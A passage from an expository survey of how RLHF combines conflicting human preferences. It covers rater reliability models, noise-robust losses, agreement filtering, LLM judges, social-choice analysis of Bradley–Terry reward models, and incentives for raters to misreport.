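This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with ln λ as the score. In a large enough population, the majority would prefer whichever response had the higher weight, and there would be no cycles unless weights were tied. The cycles arise because the number of raters stays fixed while the number of responses grows, so close votes can form a cycle by chance. A developer could predict the next user's preference better from the Bradley–Terry scores than from the panel's cycle.

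A population can still have a lasting cycle if it contains groups with conflicting priorities, as in Condorcet's example. Liu and colleagues' theorem does not show how often this happens with chatbot responses.

Even a real cycle may not affect which response is best. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote. The fourth is a Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats each alternative in a head-to-head majority vote. Under the assumptions of their theorem, such a winner becomes less likely as responses are added. With three raters and n responses, the probability falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many responses would roughly halve it. If the leading responses are nearly equal in quality, however, it may matter little which one the model gives.

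### Evidence from human judgments

Few studies have directly measured cycles in human judgments of chatbot responses, and the main preference datasets are poorly suited to measuring them. Detecting a cycle requires at least three responses to the same prompt and a comparison of each pair. HelpSteer2 has only two responses per prompt, and MultiPref averages about two pairs per prompt. InstructGPT's raters ranked several responses at once, and PRISM's participants scored them. Neither format allows one person to express a cycle, even if their preferences are cyclic.

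*Consensus and fragmentation in academic publication preferences* (Van Buskirk, Hohmann and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect evidence. In the study, 3,510 faculty members at American universities listed journals and other venues they would like to publish in, then compared them two at a time, making an average of 46 comparisons each. The researchers used these choices to estimate a ranking for each person. Only 3.3% of comparisons contradicted that person's ranking, and 55.7% of participants had no contradictions. Most inconsistencies involved venues that the person ranked low.

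These figures probably understate how often people would be inconsistent when judging chatbot responses. Academics already know the venues in their field and have career reasons to think about which are better, while raters usually see two unfamiliar texts. The researchers also tested each ranking against the same choices they had used to estimate it. Participants did not judge every pair, either. Someone with 15 venues would have 105 possible comparisons, so 46 choices could miss some cycles. However, some of the 3.3% are probably simple errors.

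The academics disagreed with one another much more than with themselves. Van Buskirk and colleagues predicted each person's choices from those of the other respondents in the same field, and were right 79.2% of the time in economics and 66.5% in computer science. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because these predictions did not use the person's own choices. The results still suggest that consistent individuals can disagree enough to make majority cycles possible, but they do not show that such cycles occur, since people can disagree just as often without producing one.

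## Filtering, weighting and replacing raters

Developers often respond to conflicting labels by assuming that some are wrong. They discard the suspect labels, give them less weight, or replace the raters with a language model.

Filtering makes sense when labels can fail to meet a standard. A rater who did not read the responses, clicked the wrong button or believed a false claim would probably want the label corrected. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of 972 judgments because of incomplete responses, failed attention checks or other abnormal behavior. A label can also break a developer's written rule, such as a rule to put accuracy before style. But a rater who prefers the short answer about necklaces has made no mistake, even if everyone else prefers the long one.

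*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) asks whether developers should remove raters who give too many unexpected answers, and notes that technical reports often give only some of the reasons for such choices, or none.

### Estimating each rater's reliability

A majority vote counts every rater equally. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate raters' error rates when nobody knows the right answers. They had patient records in mind, where doctors may record different answers to the same question. Their algorithm works as follows:

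1. Guess the true label of each item, for example from the share of votes.
2. Use these guesses to estimate how often each rater gives each label when a given label is true.
3. Recalculate the probability of each true label, giving more weight to the raters who now look reliable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

For an item with labels y₁, y₂ and so on, step 3 uses

P(true label is t) ∝ π(t) · C₁(t, y₁) · C₂(t, y₂) · …

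Here π(t) is how common label t is, and C₁(t, y₁) is the estimated chance that rater 1 gives label y₁ when the true label is t.

Accounting for rater accuracy and label frequency can overturn a majority. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which two of three raters choose a label that is right for only 20% of items. These two raters choose it 75% and 65% of the time when it is true, but also 40% and 30% of the time when it is false. The third rater is more accurate and chooses the other label, which they do 10% of the time when the majority's label is true and 80% of the time when it is false. Multiplying each label's frequency by the probabilities of the three raters' choices gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975 for the majority's label and 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768 for the other, so the majority has only an 11% chance of being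 right.

The algorithm works well when true labels exist. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), it was six to seven percentage points more accurate than majority voting at recovering known categories from simulated raters' labels. According to *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013), it has a particular advantage when most raters are guessing, but it can do worse than majority voting when different raters are good at different kinds of items, because it gives most of the weight to the experts on one kind.

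Preferences cause a similar problem. Suppose three raters judge ten pairs. In six pairs, one response is plainly better and everyone chooses it. In the other four, the responses differ only in length. Raters 1 and 2 always choose the long one and rater 3 always chooses the short one. A simple version of the algorithm gives each rater a single accuracy and assumes that either response is equally likely to be better. Starting from the vote shares, it produces these estimates:

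| Round | Accuracy of raters 1 and 2 | Accuracy of rater 3 | Probability that the long response is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 67% |
| 1 | 87% | 73% | 94% |
| 2 | 97% | 62% | 99.8% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 60% | Over 99.99% |

Rater 3 is perfectly consistent but gets an accuracy of 60%, not much better than a coin flip. Using agreement between raters in this way turns a 2-to-1 difference in taste into near certainty that the long response is better. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) calls this "a popularity contest for labels".

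The full algorithm can correct for raters who favor a particular label, such as doctors who diagnose a disease too readily. That doesn't help with raters who favor short responses, because the labels are "A" and "B" and the short response should be A about half the time, so their bias looks like random error.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied Dawid–Skene to MultiPref and HelpSteer2, with "A", "B" and "tie" as the possible true preferences. Dawid–Skene assumes one true preference for every pair, although they say they do not mean to force a single correct answer. They dropped the pairs whose most probable label was a tie, then gave the rest more weight in DPO training when reliable raters agreed. With four equally reliable raters, a unanimous pair would have a weight of 0.88, a 3-to-1 split 0.59 and an even split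 0.50.

Most of the gains were small. A Llama 3 model trained with DPO on MultiPref rose from 43.7% to 46.6% on the Arena-Hard benchmark, while a Qwen 2.5 model fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. Gains were much larger with SimPO, another training method, which had done very badly on HelpSteer2 without the weights.

Some of the improvement may come from discarding difficult pairs, since Dawid–Skene labeled 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under equal voting. Dropping the pairs on which raters had reported the least confidence raised the Llama model's Arena-Hard score to 45.2%. HelpSteer2 has no rater identities, so Huang and colleagues treated the first label in every record as coming from one rater, the second as coming from another, and so on. Their method still improved most results, which suggests that the gains do not depend on identifying reliable people. Language models judge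 both benchmarks, so the results don't show how raters in the minority would have felt about the new responses.

It would be fairer to base weights on how consistently each rater judges the same pairs again. Rater 3 would give the same answers and keep full weight, while a rater who guessed would lose some. Ghafouri and colleagues propose weighting training examples by each rater's consistency, but they would also give less weight to pairs on which raters disagree, which would again reduce the influence of pairs that divide people by taste.

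### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Dawid–Skene needs several labels for at least some pairs, and many datasets have only one per pair. A noise-robust loss needs only an estimate of how often labels are wrong. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed one in *Provably Robust DPO* (2024). Write h for the reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses, ℓ(h) = −log σ(h) for the ordinary loss, and ε for the chance that a label is the wrong way round. Their loss is

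[(1 − ε) · ℓ(h) − ε · ℓ(−h)] / (1 − 2ε)

The term ℓ(−h) is the loss with the label reversed. If labels flip at random with probability ε, averaging over the flips cancels this term and leaves the loss under correct labels.

The correction depends on what the dissenting labels mean. If a share q of raters chooses the short answer, the loss is smallest when the model predicts a share of

(q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

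Suppose 70% of labels favor the short answer. Correcting for an assumed error rate of ε = 0.2 raises the model's estimate of how many people prefer it to 83%, and ε = 0.3 raises the estimate to 100%. The 100% estimate is right if every label for the long answer is a mistake, but if 30% of people actually prefer the long answer, it leaves out their preference.

The method also assumes that every label is equally likely to flip, whereas people change their answers most often on close pairs. Newer losses let the error rate vary between pairs, but as Wu points out, they still require the developer to identify the pattern of errors.

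### Deliberately corrupting labels

Wu also measured the effect of wrong labels by reversing some labels on purpose. He trained two reward models, DeBERTa with 86 million parameters and Gemma 2 with 2 billion, on 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses halved when about 16% of labels were reversed for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma. DeBERTa's accuracy at predicting which response raters chose fell only slightly, by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%.

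The Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern. If one response scores three points more than another, about 95% of raters should choose it. Reversing 16% of the labels at random lowers that share to 81%, which corresponds to a gap of only 1.4 points. But the same response still scores higher, and accuracy depends only on the order of the two scores.

Smaller gaps do little harm in themselves. If every gap shrank by half, a developer could get the same policy by halving the penalty strength β. Changes in ranking matter more. With 10% of labels reversed, DeBERTa ranked 11% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels, and with 30% reversed, it ranked 20% of pairs differently. Some rankings would probably differ even between two training runs on the same labels.

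Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with the model trained on the original labels. With half the training labels reversed, the picks were no better than random ones, because such labels contain no information about which response is better. The reward model trained on these labels tended to give longer responses higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.39. Its own scores for its picks still rose as it had more responses to choose from. This might wrongly reassure a developer, since the highest of many random scores would rise too.

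Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest gaps left the signal mostly intact, but reversing the 30% with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed it. In DeBERTa, reversing these close pairs changed the ranking of 40% of test pairs. This is worrying because raters are least reliable on close pairs. But Wu reversed every label in the targeted group, and raters who guessed would reverse only about half of them, so the experiment shows a worst case. Production reward models are also much larger than Wu's, and the larger of Wu's two models tolerated more random errors.

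Large errors can go unnoticed. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset with AI-generated labels. People found it only by inspecting the data months after release. Correcting the bug changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples.

### Filtering by agreement

Developers with several labels per pair can keep only the pairs on which raters agree, much as NVIDIA dropped high-disagreement items from HelpSteer2. This removes differences in taste along with careless labels. It also favors pairs in which one response is obviously better, and a reward model may learn little from those.

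Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this with summaries of Reddit posts. They built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: one with the highest agreement between raters, one with the lowest, one with a range of agreement levels like the full dataset's, and one sampled at random. The reward model trained on the set with a range of agreement levels was the most accurate on new comparisons, and the one trained on the lowest-agreement set was clearly the least accurate.

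The researchers also compared the reward models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries. The table gives the rank correlations for the most accurate version of each model:

| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
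| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

Training on pairs with high agreement worked best for judging whether a summary matched its source, and training on pairs with a range of agreement worked best for judging whether it was coherent and picked out the important points. Training on pairs with low agreement was worst on every measure, probably because many of those pairs had nearly even votes. For example, 22 raters split evenly over one pair of summaries about a road trip. The study kept the training sets the same size, so it doesn't measure the added harm of having less data after filtering. The test comparisons were also a random sample, which may have favored the training sets that resembled it.

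Newer results also don't support strict filtering as a general rule. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a study of engaging chatbots, had three raters judge each pair and compared training on unanimous pairs with training on less filtered labels. Labels with lower agreement still produced effective reward models, though the paper suggests that factual tasks may need stricter standards. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) kept only pairs on which several AI evaluators agreed. A Mistral model performed well after training on just 1,871 examples, but a stronger Llama model did not improve on one of the main benchmarks, and filtering slightly reduced the variety of responses.

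Developers can also use AI to find labels that look wrong. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning four preference datasets. Measured by average reward, the best method on every dataset was to remove the pairs on which most of six existing reward models disagreed with the human label. On HelpSteer2, this raised the average reward from 6.51 to 6.83, while removing the labels that GPT-4o alone considered wrong lowered it to 5.66. Reversing the suspect labels usually worked less well than removing them.

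Reversing labels can work if the reward models are accurate enough. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) combined two reward models to decide which labels to keep and which to reverse. People who checked the results agreed with 86% of the labels kept and 92% of those reversed. With an older reward model, the figures were 69% and 57%.

Cleaning can raise scores in these tests, but higher scores cannot show that it removed only errors. Yeh and Li used one reward model to grade policies trained on data that other reward models had cleaned, and all of these reward models may favor the same common tastes. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025), which concerns image generators, treats minority preferences as harmful to training. But a developer who wants a model to serve everyone needs those preferences in the data. Reward models that predict a spread of scores can keep information about them.

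### Replacing raters with language models

LLM judges are cheaper than people, and they can match careful human raters when the task has clear rules. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 language models and three political science PhD students classify texts from 14 published studies. Recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other. They also disagreed about many of the same texts, and clarifying one set of rules increased agreement among both people and capable models. But deciding whether a text fits a definition is different from saying which response one would rather receive.

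Judges do less well at predicting preferences. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) collected 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions, mostly from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout predicted 68% to 69% of these preferences correctly. A simple linear model with nine features, such as coherence and completeness, also reached 68%, though language models had scored several of the features. All three judges are now well behind the best models.

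No judge can agree with every rater when raters disagree with each other. Suppose raters split 70 to 30 on every pair. A judge that always picks the majority's choice will agree with a randomly chosen rater 70% of the time, while two randomly chosen raters will agree with each other 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). An LLM judge can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with one another, yet never choose what the minority prefers.

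LLM judges are not always consistent either. Jahan and colleagues found preference cycles in 4.7% of GPT-4o's judgments of three answers, 12.2% of Llama 4's and 15.3% of Gemini 2.5's. Random choices would produce cycles at least 25% of the time. The study did not measure cycles in people's judgments of the same answers, so it is unclear whether people would be more consistent.

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open models as judges three times each on identical prompts. The most consistent, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of chatbot comparisons. This implies that pairs of runs agreed 61% to 74% of the time on average, which is not clearly better than the 68% rate at which people repeated their verdicts in the small chatbot retest. Turning off random sampling makes a judge repeat itself, but it slightly lowered all three models'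 accuracy on a test of factual consistency. Taking the majority verdict of three randomly sampled runs raised accuracy by one to three percentage points.

Wu tested whether model judges would stick to a choice when told they had made the opposite one. Fifteen models each compared 200 pairs and explained their choices. When a calm follow-up message attributed the opposite choice to them, nine models accepted it at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33%. The abstract reports that acceptance rose to over 50% when the models had not written down their reasoning, but that figure comes from one model, DeepSeek-R1, and six models still caught nearly every error. When openly pressed to reconsider, the median model gave in 91% of the time.

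These results matter most when a judge takes part in a longer conversation, because in ordinary labeling nobody argues with the judge or misreports its choice. The results also can't be compared directly with Wu's human experiment, in which people missed 91% of swaps, because the models still had access to both responses.

A different problem arises when the judge is confident and people are divided. Zhang and colleagues recorded how often an LLM judge picked a winner instead of declaring a tie:

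| Human raters' preferences | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreed on a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverged | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Diverged strongly | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner as often when people were divided as when they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner somewhat less often across all the pairs that divided people, but not on the pairs that divided them strongly. Picking a winner is reasonable if the developer only wants to know what most people prefer. But the developer can't tell from the verdict whether many people would object to it.

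When human raters were divided over whether a model should refuse a request, the judge chose the response that complied in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. Zhang and colleagues also examined the 50 prompts that they predicted would be most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. In all 21 cases where one model complied and the other refused, the benchmark's judge chose the one that complied. Models that asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request lost in five of six cases. A developer who trained on these verdicts would adopt the judge's policy on refusals and clarification without having chosen it.

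Bias toward particular demographic groups may be a smaller problem. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found little difference in how well language models agreed with different groups. Disagreement among the human raters was by far the best predictor of where the models differed from them. Similar agreement with every group is reassuring, but the models could still be siding with the majority within each one. For example, a judge that always chose the longer response would be consistent, produce no cycles, and might agree equally well with men and women, but it would always choose against the preference of people who like short answers.

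*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) offers a statistical procedure that developers can use to decide whether a language model can replace human raters before making the change. For subjective tasks, the paper suggests giving extra weight to raters from minority groups, or to cases in which a single rater flags a problem that the others missed. The developer still has to decide whose judgments should get that weight.

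## How a single reward model combines conflicting preferences

A developer who keeps every label and counts every rater equally still has to turn conflicting labels into one score per response. This is a kind of election, with labels as votes and responses as candidates. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one collective decision, covers the voting rules for such elections. Training a reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss applies one of these rules, though developers seldom choose it deliberately.

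### The Borda theorem

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, under ideal conditions, Bradley–Terry training gives one response a higher reward than another exactly when its Borda score is higher. In a Borda count, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival that the voter ranks lower. A response's Borda score is its share of the possible points, or the average probability that a rater prefers it to another response from the set.

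Halpern and colleagues give a short proof:

1. Suppose training raises the score of response y slightly. The loss changes in proportion to the average, over the responses z, of σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y over z). This is y's predicted win rate minus its actual win rate.
2. When the loss is as low as possible, no small change to a score can reduce it, so this difference must be zero for every response. Each response's predicted win rate therefore equals its actual win rate, which is its Borda score.
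3. Let f(t) be the predicted win rate of a response with score t against the whole set. (A response's comparison with itself counts as a tie, which adds the same amount for every response.) Raising t raises every term in the average, so f always increases with t.
4. Every response's Borda score equals f of its reward, with the same f for all of them. A higher Borda score therefore means a higher reward, and the reverse.

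The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had found the equality in step 2 by 1929, while working out how to rate players in tournaments.

The theorem applies to any hidden context, which is Siththaranjan and colleagues' term for a source of conflict that is missing from the reward model's input. Hidden context may be the rater's identity, instructions, or passing mood. For example, a reward model trained on both the helpfulness and the harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF has to combine the two standards, because its input doesn't include which one produced a given label.

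The ideal conditions are hard to meet. The developer needs unlimited comparisons to learn the exact share of raters who prefer each response. The model must be free to give any response any score, whereas a real reward model computes scores from the text and cannot change one without affecting others. The developer must also draw pairs from the set at random, using a fixed procedure.

If that last condition doesn't hold, a different response can come first. In Condorcet's three-rater cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by two votes to one, all three responses have a Borda score of 0.5. If the dataset lacks comparisons of A with C, training can fit the other two pairs exactly, which gives A a reward 1.39 points higher than C's even though most raters prefer C to A. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the same kind of cycle to make this point about RLHF.

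### A compromise or the majority's choice

Suppose 51 of 100 raters rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 49 rank them B, C, A. If developers compare every pair equally often, the results are:

| Response | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda score | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 51% | 51% | 0.51 | 2 |
| B | 49% | – | 100% | 0.745 | 1 |
| C | 49% | 0% | – | 0.245 | 0 |

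Most raters rank response A first, so it beats both B and C and is the Condorcet winner. But the reward model scores B highest, with best-fitting scores that put B 0.71 points above A and A 0.80 points above C. The model predicts that 67% of raters prefer B to A (the actual share is 49%) and that 82% prefer B to C (the actual share is 100%). Step 2 of the proof requires only that these two errors cancel in B's average, which they do. Reinforcement learning at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of B over A by about 1,200.

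B may well be the better answer, because nobody ranks it last, while 49 raters rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favoring broadly acceptable responses over those that divide people, though critics object that it rewards blandness.

The Borda count can also override much larger majorities. In a five-person example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), red beats blue even though three of the five people rank blue first. The majority that can be overridden grows with the number of responses. With ten responses, A could be the first choice of 89% of raters and still lose to B, if they all rank B second and the remaining 11% rank B first and A last. A would win 89% of its comparisons with the other responses, while B would win 90% because every rater prefers it to the other eight.

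Developers who take a majority vote on each pair before training, as many do, get a different rule. Every pair then has a single winner, so a response's Borda score becomes the share of contests it wins. This is the Copeland rule, and it ranks A first in the example, followed by B and C. (Unless the votes form a cycle, the ordinary loss would push the scores apart forever, so developers need a small penalty on large scores.)

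Social choice theorists judge voting rules by axioms, or properties a good rule should have. Condorcet consistency requires a rule to rank the Condorcet winner first whenever there is one. Pairwise majority consistency requires it to reproduce the majority's preference on every pair whenever those preferences form a ranking. The Copeland rule satisfies both axioms, and the Borda count satisfies neither. *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* proves that the Borda count still fails key axioms with a penalty for moving the policy away from its starting point.

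Majority labels satisfy the majority axioms, but they are a fragile basis for training when raters are almost evenly split. The 51–49 preference for A over B counts as much as the unanimous preference for B over C. If two of A's supporters switched to B, B would win every contest and replace A at the top. Under the Borda count, the same change would only move A from 0.51 to 0.49 and B from 0.745 to 0.755. Majority labels are especially fragile if some raters would answer differently the next day.

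### Why comparisons cannot reveal average benefit

The Borda and Copeland rules both ignore how much people care. Suppose a change to a chatbot makes 80% of its users better off by one unit and 20% worse off by ten. The average effect is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, but 80% of users prefer the change. With only two options, both rules follow the majority, so they choose the change.

In a hypothetical case from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. Those customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for most users, but some miss information they need to afford college.

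A better training method cannot fix this if comparisons are its only input. If the 20% lost one unit instead of ten, the average effect would be +0.6, but the labels would be exactly the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that for any method that learns scores from such comparisons alone, there is a population for which it gets the order of average utilities wrong.

People waver less when they care more, so random wavering gives some information about the strength of preferences, but not enough to determine whether a change helps users on average. Suppose 80% of users gain one unit from a change and the rest lose ten. If users choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, those who gain choose the change 73% of the time, and 58.5% of all labels favor it. If the rest lose only three units, the figure is 59.4%. The labels are almost the same, yet the average effect is −1.2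 units in the first case and +0.2 in the second. Halpern and colleagues note that developers need richer information, such as several comparisons per rater or the time each choice took.

The Borda score of a response y is the average, across raters, of the share of responses that each rater values less than y, so each rater contributes y's position in their own ranking instead of its value to them. A response that would be disastrous for some people is therefore penalized no more than a mildly disliked response would be if they ranked it last.

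Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the difference in a simulation with options numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone valued an option below 0.8 at its own number. From 0.8 upward, half the population valued an option at twice its number and the other half at zero, so its average value still equaled its number. An option at 0.9 is therefore better on average than one at 0.79, but its Borda score is only 0.5, compared with 0.89 for the option at 0.79. The model's learned scores closely followed the Borda scores.

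Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by average utility if individual values vary randomly around each response's average, and vary in the same way for every response. This assumption is plausible for small differences in taste, but not when one response matters enormously to a few people. However, a rule that took full account of strong preferences could let the people with the most extreme views decide the outcome, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

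### Reward models that contradict every rater

If every rater prefers one response to another, the reward model should score the preferred response higher. This axiom is called Pareto optimality, and the Borda count satisfies it. A real reward model may violate it because it can't set each response's score freely.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied linear reward models. A language model converts each response into a fixed list of numbers, called features, and the reward is a weighted sum of these features. Training adjusts only the weights. The researchers proved that a linear reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, or with a wide range of similar losses, can violate both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency, even with complete data.

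Their proof uses two groups of raters and three responses. To make it concrete, let the two features be length and accuracy, both relative to response C. Suppose 60% of raters value length and accuracy equally, while 40% want short responses and don't care about accuracy:

| Response | Length | Accuracy | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
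| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The groups rank the responses in opposite orders, so the best-fitting scores for A, B and C are evenly spaced, as are the responses' lengths. The model can therefore achieve the best fit by weighting length at about 0.27 and accuracy at zero.

We can extend the example by adding a near-copy of each response. The copy of C is very slightly shorter than C, and its gain in accuracy is twice as large as its reduction in length. The larger group prefers this copy because the gain in accuracy outweighs the lost length, and the smaller group prefers it because it is shorter. If all the copies are close enough to their originals, the weights hardly change. The model then scores the copy of C lower than C, even though every rater prefers the copy.

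In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) compare the model's weights to a limited budget. When raters disagree, the loss penalizes a large gap in scores because the model then assigns the minority's labels a very low probability. This keeps the weights small, and training allocates them to comparisons that are common or between very different responses. Even a unanimous comparison has little influence if its responses are nearly identical.

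A more flexible reward model does not necessarily prevent Pareto violations. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that they remain possible when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitable limits on its parameters. They conjecture that the same is true of transformers, the kind of network behind language models. The proofs do not cover reward models that learn their features during training, as production models do. The violations in the proofs also involve carefully placed responses, so the results do not show that violations are common.

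Unanimity is also rare in a large group of raters. Hollender and Kraiczy consider respecting it more important when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as being helpful and avoiding toxicity. A violation would then mean that the reward model prefers a response that is both less helpful and more toxic than the alternative.

Hollender and Kraiczy propose fixing this by balancing the comparison data. Each comparison defines an arrow from one response's features to the other's. If the arrows point in all directions equally often and have the same length, and at least two voters have different priorities, a linear reward model satisfies Pareto optimality. Equal coverage of directions is not enough if the lengths vary. Developers could equalize the lengths by rescaling the loss, but balancing the directions may require reweighting comparisons or collecting new ones. Hollender and Kraiczy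 leave the details to future work.

Balanced data does not restore pairwise majority consistency, and Hollender and Kraiczy question whether a reward model should satisfy this axiom. If raters fall into two groups, the axiom requires the reward to follow the first group completely when it makes up 51% of raters, and the second group completely when the first makes up 49%. Many developers would rather blend the two groups' preferences.

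Ge and colleagues proposed changing the voting rule instead. They prove that any linear rule that uses only majority results sometimes violates Pareto optimality. Their rule, leximax Copeland, considers only rankings that a linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Among these, it places the response with the most majority wins as high as possible, then the next, and so on. It satisfies both axioms, but a developer would have to replace the usual training loss with a search over rankings. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a more practical algorithm that accepts incomplete rankings and preference cycles. It produces fewer violations than a linear Bradley–Terry model, but doing this efficiently for large sets of responses remains an open problem.

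*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) divides a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. One part comes from features too coarse to tell responses apart, and it shrinks as the features become more detailed. The other comes from conflicts, such as majority cycles, that no single set of scores can fit. More detailed features can expose more of these conflicts because the model can now distinguish responses that previously looked identical. In tests on simulated data and three real datasets, including one of chatbot responses, the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

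### Near-duplicate responses

The Borda count depends on which responses are in the set, and language models often produce many versions of the same answer. In the 51/49 example, A would beat B without C. If C is a slightly worse paraphrase of B, adding it moves B into first place because B always beats C.

Adding a paraphrase of a response can change the result even when raters like both versions equally. In the earlier cycle, A, B and C all have a Borda score of 0.5. If a paraphrase of B is added, raters split evenly between the two versions, and their existing preferences stay the same. But A now has two opponents that it beats two-thirds of the time, so its score rises to 0.56, while C's falls to 0.44.

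Researchers call these near-duplicates clones. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) defines a training method as robust to approximate clones if, when a response sufficiently similar to an existing one is added, the two get almost the same reward and all other rewards hardly change. Standard Bradley–Terry training fails this test. Exact copies are easy to remove, but paraphrases are harder to catch. The number of paraphrases in a dataset depends on how the developer sampled responses as well as on what people want.

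The repair gives less weight to responses that are close to others in the dataset. A response's weight is the probability that it is the nearest one in the dataset to a random point in the space of possible responses. The loss for each pair is multiplied by the weights of both responses. Two clones roughly share the weight that either would have alone. In the cycle example, B and its copy would each count as half an opponent, and all the Borda scores would return to 0.5.

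The proof assumes that raters' preferences change gradually as responses change. Whether this holds depends on how the developer measures similarity. A text embedding might place "take 5 mg" close to "take 50 mg", and a method that treated these as clones would tend to give them similar scores. Halpern and colleagues point out that the method replaces the problem of finding duplicates with the problem of deciding when two responses are close. Removing the influence of clones also isn't always desirable. If the original dataset was unrepresentative, additional responses may be useful because they change the scores.

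### Incentives to misreport

Raters who understand the Borda count can sometimes get a better result by lying. In the 51/49 example, A's supporters lose because they truthfully say they prefer B to C. If 48 of the 51 claimed to prefer C to B, B's Borda score would fall from 0.745 to 0.505, and A would win with 0.51.

Other voting rules share this weakness. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) cites the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards strategic votes. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that two methods designed for raters with diverse preferences also reward misreporting. With one of them, a single strategic rater can reduce the group's welfare almost to zero in the worst case.

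Some ways of combining preferences give raters no reason to lie. For simpler questions, one is to take the median. Suppose three raters want a chatbot's level of caution to be 2, 5 and 9 on a ten-point scale, and the developer uses the median, 5. The rater who wants 9 gains nothing by saying 10, because the median stays at 5, whereas the average would rise from 5.3 to 5.7. Another is random dictatorship, the main example in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026). The developer picks one rater at random and follows that person's preferences, so lying can only hurt the rater who does it. But few developers would want to choose at random whose values a widely used model follows.

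Manipulation would usually be difficult in practice. A paid rater sees a small share of the pairs, doesn't know how others will vote, and may not care how the model turns out. The risk is greater when a few people supply most of the labels, as happened at one stage of HH-RLHF, or when a chatbot's users can coordinate their feedback. But people are willing to adjust their answers to influence the outcome, as they did in the ultimatum game experiments.

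### Why practice may fare better

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works so well if its reward models fail such basic axioms. They point out that most datasets have only one label per pair, so each response in a pair wins either 0% or 100% of the votes, just as it would after a majority vote. They prove that Bradley–Terry training on such data ranks the Condorcet winner first, if there is one. For datasets with several labels per pair, they recommend taking a majority vote before training.

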